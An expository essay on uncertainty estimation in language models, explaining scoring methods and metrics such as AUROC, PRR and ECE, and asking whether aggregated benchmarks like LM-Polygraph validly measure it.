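# Whether aggregated benchmarks can validly measure uncertainty estimation in language models

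## What uncertainty estimation is and how it is scored

Uncertainty estimation for language models means attaching a number to each answer a model gives, so that a person or a program can decide how far to rely on it. This is useful because a model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. The number is called an uncertainty score, and a higher score means the answer deserves less trust. The procedure that produces the score is an uncertainty estimation method. Many authors report the reverse quantity, confidence, which is one minus the uncertainty score when scores lie between 0 and 1.

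An uncertainty score is only useful if the system acts differently when the score is high. The simplest response is to withhold the answer and pass the question to a human operator, which *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes as a safety mechanism for fields such as healthcare. The system can also send the question to a stronger model or search for more information. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) computes uncertainty from token probabilities and runs a document search only for questions above a threshold. On two sets of factual questions, raising the threshold allowed more uncertain answers to be given without a search, and the accuracy of the answers given without a search fell steadily. The system can also ask the user for clarification. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification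 Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told to "find me a shirt", which would do better to ask about size and colour first.

### Where the scores come from

The cheapest methods use the probabilities with which the model chose its tokens. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *L* tokens to a question *x* is the product

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x),$$

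and one minus this product, or its negative logarithm, serves as the uncertainty score. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score is nearly free. But products shrink with length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60 and forty give 0.13, whatever the answer is about. Averaging the logarithms per token reduces this bias without removing it, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note.

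Token probabilities also treat a change of wording as a change of answer. Methods based on agreement get around this by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. The best-known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. It samples a set of answers, uses a smaller model to group together those that imply each other in both directions, adds up the probability of each group *c*, and takes the entropy over groups:

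$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting the samples in each group works about as well as using the model's probabilities, so the method can be used when only the model's text is available.

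Measuring uncertainty by agreement fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the model then gets a low uncertainty score. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. Semantic entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) argue for scoring each answer separately, and found that these scores more reliably predicted whether the answer was correct.

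Hybrid methods combine the two signals. CoCoA, from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), multiplies the improbability of an answer by its average difference in meaning from other sampled answers, which requires extra sampling. If the samples all agree with the answer, the product is near zero even when the answer's wording has a low probability under the model.

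Another method, stated confidence, prompts the model for a number, say from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works through any interface, but Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that the number may reflect a learned style of communication and that it shifts with the wording of the prompt. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the token "True" as the confidence score.

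A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer is right from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes two probes instead of one. The first estimates how often the fact occurred in the model's training text, and the second estimates how ambiguous or conflicting the model's knowledge is. Both need only a single pass through the model, but they also need training data. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested got worse when they trained it on one dataset and used it on another.

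Finally, ensembles compare several versions of a model. Where separately trained versions disagree, the training data probably did not determine the answer. Ensembles are a very strong baseline in classification, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that training several language models is often prohibitively expensive. Some researchers train only a small add-on set of weights for each member (a "LoRA ensemble"), but *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still classes that as expensive.

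### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

An uncertainty score can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. For example, about 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is enough for withholding the most doubtful tenth of a system's answers, but telling a doctor that an answer has an 80% chance of being right requires calibration.

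Suppose a model answers six questions, with these results:

| Answer | Confidence | Uncertainty score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | right |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| C | 0.85 | 0.15 | wrong |
| D | 0.65 | 0.35 | right |
| E | 0.60 | 0.40 | wrong |
| F | 0.55 | 0.45 | wrong |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score *u* than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half:

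$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(u_{\text{wrong}}>u_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12P(u_{\text{wrong}}=u_{\text{right}}).$$

The three wrong answers (C, E and F) and three right ones (A, B and D) make nine pairs. E and F each have a higher uncertainty score than all three right answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. C scores higher than A and B but lower than D, which adds two more. Eight of the nine pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

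The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, starts from the act of discarding. Throw away the most uncertain answer, then the next, and record the average quality of what remains each time. The area under that curve, compared with the areas for random discarding and for a perfect ordering (the "oracle"), gives

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unc}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

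In the example, accuracy starts at 0.50 and goes to 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as answers are discarded in the order F, E, D, C, B. The mean of those six values is 0.753. A perfect ordering would discard the three wrong answers first and average 0.808, while random discarding would average 0.50. PRR is the gain over random discarding, 0.253, divided by the gain from a perfect ordering, 0.308, which gives 0.82. A PRR of zero means the ordering is no better than chance, and negative values are possible. PRR also accepts graded marks, such as a quality score for a translation, whereas AUROC needs each answer marked right or wrong. A PRR computed over part of the curve may differ from one computed over the full curve, so readers have to check how much of it a study uses. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) stops at 75% of answers discarded, on the grounds that nobody would run a system that rejects everything.

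For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error, ECE. It sorts the *n* answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin *b*, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers *n<sub>b</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

With bins 0.25 wide, A, B and C share the top bin. Their mean confidence is 0.90 and two of the three are right, a gap of 0.233. D, E and F share another bin, with a mean confidence of 0.60 and one of the three right, a gap of 0.267. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.25. The model is overconfident by about 25 percentage points on average.

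The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and the example's is 0.253. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is harder to game than ECE but also harder to interpret.

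Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and PRR don't change, but ECE drops from 0.25 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.191. Replacing every confidence with 0.5, the model's overall accuracy, gives a perfect ECE of zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the score no longer distinguishes any answer from any other. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that constant predictors in general can be calibrated and useless. Even the Brier score is slightly better for the constant (0.250) than for the original confidences (0.253), which were overconfident but informative.

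Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. For the six confidences after the subtraction, one wide bin gives an ECE of 0, the two bins used above give 0.017, and a separate bin for each answer gives 0.42. Using only six answers exaggerates the effect, but Lin, Lan and colleagues report that the choice of bins can change which method scores better in real comparisons.

Calibration and ranking ability can also diverge in practice. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the model stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got only 65.1% right. The AUROC was 0.548, so its stated confidence was close to useless for ranking answers as well as inflated. On yes/no questions, token probability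 had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.673 against 0.646) but a worse ECE (0.203 against 0.183). These differences are small, and the ECE for token probability depends partly on how Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the raw values to lie between 0 and 1, since a sequence probability is not a probability of being correct.

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be useful. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) used such confidence to choose which questions to look up, and this helped even compared with a control condition that ran the same number of searches. Good calibration also does not guarantee good choices. A program that generates several lines of reasoning for one question has to pick among them, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with strong overall calibration are often poor at separating right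 from wrong within a single question.

### One valid answer or several

All of these metrics penalize a high uncertainty score on a correct answer, but whether that score is a fault depends on the source of the uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate it with a model that is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The only right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, even with identical instructions. Better information about the drug would make its answers consistent.

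*Why Don't You Know?* includes the request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." Camels and scorpions are both correct answers. A model with perfect knowledge could still name a different animal each time, and uncertainty that remains despite perfect knowledge is aleatoric. If a model named ten desert animals equally often, its semantic entropy would be the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. That is seven times the value for the mostly-Paris model above, even though all ten answers are right.

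A question can also be ambiguous. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The answer could be 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. People usually count this uncertainty as aleatoric too, but the label is debatable. Matsnev relays an argument that the same uncertainty is irreducible if the system must answer now, but reducible if it may ask a follow-up question.

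Each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response. If the model lacks knowledge, it should search or consult a human expert; if the request is unclear, it should ask the user a question; and in the case of the desert animal, it needs to do nothing. Most methods return one number for all three. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes, for instance, that token likelihood cannot by itself separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Asking for separate numbers can help. Matsnev had models report their confidence in the next action and their doubt about the request separately, in a simulated household where half the tasks lacked a needed detail. The models were scored on whether they asked questions at the right times, using an F1 score that combines the share of unclear requests they caught with the share of their questions that were warranted. Averaged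 over five models, this score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number.

If a dataset of sotorasib questions also includes desert-animal questions, semantic entropy will assign high uncertainty to many correct answers. Its AUROC will therefore probably fall, even though the method hasn't changed.

### From questions to one number

A typical evaluation goes through the same steps in the same order. The main experiment of Farquhar and colleagues is a good specimen:

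1. Choose the questions. They took five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, search-engine queries and mathematical word problems.
2. Have a model answer them. They used six models from three families.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong with a correctness function, which may be a fixed rule or another language model acting as judge. They checked their marks against human ones.
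4. Compute an uncertainty score for every answer with each method under comparison. For semantic entropy they sampled ten extra answers per question.
5. Compute a metric, here AUROC, for each dataset and model.
6. Average the results.

Testing each method on five datasets with six models gives thirty AUROC values per method. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698, entropy without grouping by meaning 0.691, and the probe 0.687. Vashurin and colleagues follow much the same order with PRR as the metric.

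The 0.790 average for semantic entropy depends on which questions were included and what counted as an error, so it is not a fixed property of the method. Farquhar and colleagues report it without a standard error because the spread of the thirty values behind it has more to do with the datasets and models they selected than with the method. They also note that the scoring counts every kind of mistake, including consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot catch, although the method was meant to detect confabulations. Other comparisons give further reason for caution. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods and named two agreement-based ones best overall, while Wang and Zhang tested 24 and found none that led in every setting.

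A reader who picks a method by its average score assumes that the score reflects how well the method separates answers to trust from answers to check, including on questions outside the benchmark. The score may instead mostly reflect the choices made in the first three steps.

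## Stating what a benchmark score is supposed to show

Suppose a new uncertainty estimation method averages an AUROC of 0.79 on a benchmark. Its developers might claim that the method ranks errors well across a range of tasks, that it works whatever the cause of the uncertainty, or that it reveals the model's knowledge of its own limits. The score alone is good evidence only for the first claim.

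The *average-ranking claim* is that a method ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, on average, over a stated mix of tasks. A benchmark can support this claim directly if the answers are marked reliably and the questions are a fair sample of the mix. The claim covers only that mix, so a law firm learns little from an average taken mostly over trivia questions.

The *every-regime claim* is that the method ranks errors well in each uncertainty regime. A regime is a set of questions where the uncertainty comes from one identified source or one known mix of sources. An average can't establish this claim. A method with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.50 on three regimes has the same average as a method that gets 0.76 on all three, but the first does no better than chance on one regime. The claim needs a separate result for each regime, with enough right and wrong answers in each to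 make the result stable. Some regimes also need a different test. If nearly every answer is valid, as with the request for a desert animal, there are hardly any wrong answers to rank, so the benchmark's designers have to say what a good uncertainty score would look like there.

The *self-knowledge claim* is that the model has information about how uncertain it is and why. If so, the uncertainty score should rise when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a method reports separate numbers for separate sources of uncertainty, each number should track its own source. The information should also be specific to this model, since a score that only identifies questions everyone finds hard could still rank errors quite well.

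### Construct validity and its two tests

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes predicting an outcome from measuring a quality that no available criterion fully defines. If a tester only wants to predict an outcome, that outcome is the criterion, and a correlation with it is enough. A quality that no available criterion fully defines is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects it.

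Cronbach and Meehl suppose that a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones, because a measure of ambition should correlate with social class and career aims.

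Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two halves of this reasoning. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other properties. This is unrelated to discrimination, the ability to rank errors. Their classic example of failure is a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three parts of the test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of a general mental test, so there was no sign of a separate social intelligence.

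Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score mixes the property with the method of measuring it. For example, two uncertainty scores computed from the same ten sampled answers may agree because they share the samples. A better test of convergent validity would compare scores obtained by different methods, such as semantic entropy and stated confidence, on questions about obscure facts. To show discriminant validity, a score meant to measure missing knowledge should stay low on the desert-animal request.

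Few benchmark designers do this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, but two of its eight recommendations fit uncertainty especially well. One is to define the phenomenon and measure its components separately, and the other is to check that unrelated abilities are not driving the score.

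Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to turn the two validity tests into numbers. The starting point is a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few hidden capabilities:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here *x* lists one language model's benchmark scores, *f* its hidden capabilities and *e* the errors specific to each benchmark. Each entry in *L*, called a loading, shows how strongly one capability is linked to one score. Two arithmetic tests should both load on the same capability (convergent validity), and a geography test should load on it less (discriminant validity).

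Kearns fitted such models to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks had in common. Kearns concluded that this factor, which looks like general ability, was largely a proxy for the models' size, with which it was correlated (R² = 0.47). A revised version added size as an explicit variable and used an S-shaped curve to relate capability to score. It found three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

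Kearns credits the size variable with showing that the big factor was illusory. However, a version with the curve and no size variable split the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to be mostly responsible for that result. The revised model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than a rival approach, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The approach is promising for uncertainty benchmarks, where question difficulty or model accuracy could be mistaken for a general ability to estimate uncertainty, as size was mistaken for general ability here.

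### Uncertainty has no answer key

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Position*, arguing that there is nothing to validate against because nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be about a given question. If a model reports 80% confidence, there is no known true figure to compare it with. Evaluators therefore use correctness as a substitute and check whether high uncertainty goes with wrong answers, as AUROC does. Chen and colleagues compare this to calibrating a spring scale with a rubber band, since correctness is itself hard to establish for open-ended questions and errors in marking answers distort the metric.

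They add that most current methods, like semantic entropy, miss consistent errors. They also found that the questions rated as uncertain differ from method to method. On one science dataset with one model, they took the 10% of questions that each method scored as most uncertain. Their overlap figures imply that the lists from semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15% of their questions, where chance alone would give 10%. Other pairs of methods shared about 24% and 37%. This is poor convergent validity, although Cronbach and Meehl point out that a disagreement between two tests does not show which one is at fault.

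The argument does very little damage to the average-ranking claim, because correctness itself is what matters to a user who wants to know which answers to check. Chen and colleagues come close to granting this when they consider the objection that a good uncertainty score should report what the model believes, so that a model with a firm false belief ought to get a low uncertainty score. They reply that such a score would be useless as a safeguard, and that an uncertainty score is valuable only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. That reply is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that correctness is only a proxy. The worry about marking remains, and it is serious but practical.

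Averaging is the problem for the every-regime claim. Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate AUROC, so a method can score 0.80 and still give high confidence to a dangerous error. They propose reporting the share of wrong answers a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This is a sensible way to look at the errors that matter most, but it needs a lot of data, because with 1,000 right answers a single false alarm already reaches the limit.

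The self-knowledge claim is the hardest to support because it concerns the model's uncertainty, but answers are graded only for correctness. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated overall, 80% may not have been the right confidence for a particular answer. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions whose exact answer probabilities the designers know.

Even without such questions, the lack of an answer key does not necessarily rule out validation. Construct validation is meant for such cases, and temperature was once one of them. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people began with the sense of touch, found that the expansion of mercury roughly agreed with it, and came to trust the thermometer more because its readings were more regular and a theory of heat explained them. But that trust depended on agreement with other measurements, and the low overlaps suggest that uncertainty scores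 do not yet have such agreement.

### Whether the components come apart

If a method reports epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, the two numbers should behave differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on image classifiers in 2024, with 19 methods and 13 tasks. Many of the methods produce several predictions for one image, for example from several trained networks, and a standard formula splits the total uncertainty in two:

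$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions *p<sub>θ</sub>*, and the epistemic part is the disagreement among them. If one of two networks assigns probability 1 to "cat" and the other assigns probability 1 to "dog", the total is 0.69 nats, all of it epistemic. If both assign 0.5 to each label, the total is the same but all aleatoric.

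In practice, the two parts had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, across all twelve methods that allowed the split. Some correlation is unavoidable, because images that people find ambiguous are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. So the formula's two numbers carry mostly the same information, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

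The researchers also tested scores against outside evidence for each component. For aleatoric uncertainty they used disagreement among human labellers, and for epistemic uncertainty the ability to spot corrupted images. One method, Mahalanobis, which measures how far an image lies from the training data, was the best at spotting corruption and did not correlate with human disagreement. This shows that the two components can be separated, but the success is narrow because the researchers had fitted the method to corruption of the same severity as in the test, and its lead vanished at the next severity level.

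No method was best at everything. Two greatly improved calibration but ranked errors no better than an ordinary classifier. On nine of the 13 tasks, the order of the methods on ImageNet also differed substantially from their order on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, so even the average-ranking claim calls for caution.

With language models, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*, asked a similar question about programs that search through many lines of reasoning. Such a program may want varied answers at one moment and correct ones at another, so they defined four targets:

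- Answer uncertainty is the entropy of the model's sampled answers.
- Correctness uncertainty is the entropy of whether those answers are right or wrong.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the answers within each rephrasing of the question.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between rephrasings, using the same formula as for images.

Guo and colleagues estimated these quantities by sampling many times from three small open models on four datasets, then compared them with six existing uncertainty scores. Most of the scores tracked answer, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more closely than correctness uncertainty. Scores based on token probabilities showed this pattern most strongly, stated confidence was less consistent, and a score based on shared wording was weak throughout.

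The finding supports naming a target before choosing a score, but two of the definitions are doubtful. Correctness uncertainty is an entropy, and entropy is symmetric, so a question the model gets right 90% of the time has the same correctness uncertainty (0.33) as one it gets right 10% of the time. A score that perfectly separated those two questions would perform poorly against this target. Guo and colleagues found that correctness uncertainty tracked accuracy poorly and attributed this to poor calibration, but the symmetry alone could produce that result. Most of the six scores did show some relation to accuracy.

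The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is also questionable. If a model is divided between the two sotorasib answers in the same proportion under every rephrasing, the formula classifies its lack of knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty. A benchmark that uses these quantities as ground truth will contain the same error.

### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty

A model could be confident on easy questions and doubtful on hard ones without having any information specific to itself. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for what they call individuated metacognition. This is a model's ability to judge, without first working out the answer, what it can do on a given question, beyond what a signal common to all models explains. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer yes or no on whether they could solve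 questions from six benchmarks of general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

Simple correlations between such replies mislead, because one model may answer yes to nearly everything and another to very little even though the same questions are hard for both. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each reply shows whether a hidden continuous signal crossed the model's own threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden signals. On SQuAD, which they turned into a general-knowledge test by removing its source passages, a single factor explained about 55% of the variance in confidence. The order of questions by difficulty was mostly the same across models, but the models differed in how readily they answered yes. The pattern was less clear on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, and Moran and Whiting treat those factor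 results as exploratory.

The models' shared idea of difficulty was only partly accurate. On SQuAD, the questions' positions on the confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with their positions on a matching factor for actual performance. Without the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. It also fell on most of the other benchmarks, for example from 0.43 to 0.08 on the olympiad mathematics set. One exception was a version of the mathematics test in which models judged their ability after succeeding with full information. There, the correlation barely changed (0.36 to 0.34).

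Their most direct test compares pairs of models to see whether the one more confident that it can answer a question does better on it. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 when they match perfectly. The averages were 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MathBench, a set of competition problems. Even these small values arose mostly because some models are better overall, and they vanished among models of similar accuracy, except on MathBench. The correlation there came from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning, and that model often solved the problem when asked only whether it could.

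Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict which answers would be right. They compared this with the average confidence of all the models:

| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, all models' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
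| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |

On SQuAD, a score that is the same for every model reached an AUROC of 0.75, which would be respectable support for the average-ranking claim. The comparison is a little unfair to individual models because the shared score averages over many of them, which cancels noise. The pairwise test is therefore stronger evidence against self-knowledge.

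That evidence concerns yes-or-no statements. Moran and Whiting did not test token probabilities, probes or agreement between samples, any of which might carry information that a model's statements leave out. Their own results offer some evidence of this. On LegalBench, a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the question and in the model's reasoning about its confidence reached an AUROC of 0.788, against 0.474 for the model's replies. The classifier, unlike the model, had learned from marked answers, but the text evidently contained a usable signal.

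Whether a model should be penalized for solving the problem before estimating its confidence depends on what the score is supposed to show. Solving the problem first works well for someone deciding which answers to check, though it takes a lot of compute. If the score is supposed to show self-knowledge, the benchmark's designers could add an easy control by predicting one model's errors from another model's uncertainty scores. If the AUROC is hardly lower than with the model's own scores, the benchmark has mostly measured how hard the questions are.

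## Choosing many datasets and arriving at one number

The average-ranking claim is always about some mix of tasks, so benchmark designers have to choose a mix. Most combine several well-known datasets. LM-Polygraph, Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, is a good example of the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

LM-Polygraph was built because earlier results were hard to compare. To compute an AUROC for free-text answers, researchers had to choose a quality threshold above which an answer counted as correct, and the threshold varied between papers. Many papers also left out the simplest baseline, sequence probability (one minus the product of the token probabilities), and compared their new method with entropy-based scores that often do worse. A new method could therefore look like an improvement because it was compared with weak ones. LM-Polygraph puts nearly thirty methods into one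 code library and tests them under the same conditions, always including the simple baseline.

### The design of LM-Polygraph

The benchmark covers eleven tasks, if each language in its fact-checking test counts as one:

- Four question-answering datasets: CoQA (questions asked in conversation about a passage), TriviaQA (trivia without a source text), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8k (school mathematics problems).
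- Two translation datasets, from French and from German into English.
- One summarization dataset, XSum.
- Biographies of famous people in English, Mandarin Chinese, Arabic and Russian, where each method scores single claims instead of the whole text.

Vashurin and colleagues used at most 2,000 test items per dataset, except on MMLU, where they took 100 per subject. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, answered the questions and produced the translations and summaries. For methods that need only a model's text, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the chat versions of both open models on all the question-answering datasets except GSM8k. Other small open models wrote most of the biographies.

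Besides sequence probability and semantic entropy, five methods matter for the results:

- *CCP* (claim-conditioned probability) looks at the likeliest alternatives to each token. A smaller model decides which alternatives would keep the meaning and which would contradict it, and CCP computes how much of their combined probability keeps the meaning.
- *SAR* (shifting attention to relevance) samples several answers, gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning, and raises the probability of answers that resemble the others.
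- The *degree matrix* method also samples several answers and averages how similar they are to one another. Its best version uses a smaller model to judge whether one answer implies another.
- *Lexical similarity* does much the same by counting shared words.
- *HUQ-MD* combines a score from token probabilities with a measure of how far the input lies from training examples, as represented inside the model.

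Vashurin and colleagues score methods on whole answers by PRR, computed for discarding up to half of the answers. Each method gets one PRR per dataset, and its question-answering score is the mean of four values. Translation and summarization share a separate mean of six values, because the outputs of each of their three datasets were scored with two quality measures. Vashurin and colleagues also report each method's mean rank across the datasets. The biographies have their own tables, with AUROC as one of the metrics. LM-Polygraph therefore has no single overall score, but readers can use any of several averages to choose a best method.

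### What the extra datasets buy

These are the question-answering results for Stable LM, for seven of the 28 variants tested:

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k | Mean PRR | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 8.88 |
| CCP | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 7.38 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 8.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6.25 |
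| SAR | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7.88 |
| Degree matrix | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 8.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 14.50 |

CoQA and TriviaQA are the datasets researchers in this field have used most. Someone who tested only on those would find that the degree matrix method averages 0.50 and sequence probability 0.42, and would probably recommend sampling several answers. On MMLU and GSM8k the order reverses, with sequence probability averaging 0.44 and the degree matrix 0.31. Vashurin and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to its format, because a model that has to choose one of a few letters can't produce samples that differ in interesting ways. Testing on either pair of datasets alone would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion.

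Testing on more tasks also shows whether a method transfers. HUQ-MD has the best GSM8k result of all 28 variants with Stable LM, and its question-answering means are near the top for both models (0.42 and 0.47), but its means on translation and summarization fall to 0.08 and 0.14. SAR transfers much better. It is close to the best on question answering, and for both models its mean on translation and summarization (0.26) is the highest or tied for highest. A developer who doesn't yet know what users will ask therefore has a reason to prefer SAR that results from a single dataset couldn't provide.

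Testing several models matters too. Mean token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty about each next token, has a PRR of 0.08 on MMLU with Stable LM and 0.45 with Mistral. Researchers who tested only one of these models could have concluded that the method was useless or quite good, depending on which model they chose.

### The average order and the order on each task

In the table above, the first six methods have means between 0.40 and 0.43. Their scores on single datasets differ much more, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37 on CoQA and from 0.27 to 0.50 on GSM8k. Their strengths and weaknesses happen to balance out over these four datasets, and adding a fifth could put almost any of them ahead.

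Sequence probability shares the highest mean PRR but is the best method on only one dataset, MMLU. On each of the other three, at least nine variants beat it. Lexical similarity has the best mean rank, although it is not the best on any dataset, because it is never far behind the best method. With Mistral, sequence probability, CCP and SAR all have a mean PRR of 0.48, and SAR has the best mean rank. The best method on average therefore depends on the model and on whether one averages the PRRs or the ranks.

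For someone with a particular task in mind, the leaders on each dataset are more informative:

- The degree matrix method leads or shares the lead on CoQA and TriviaQA with both models.
- On MMLU the leaders are sequence probability (Stable LM) and CCP (Mistral), which both work from token probabilities.
- On GSM8k they are HUQ-MD (Stable LM) and CCP (Mistral).
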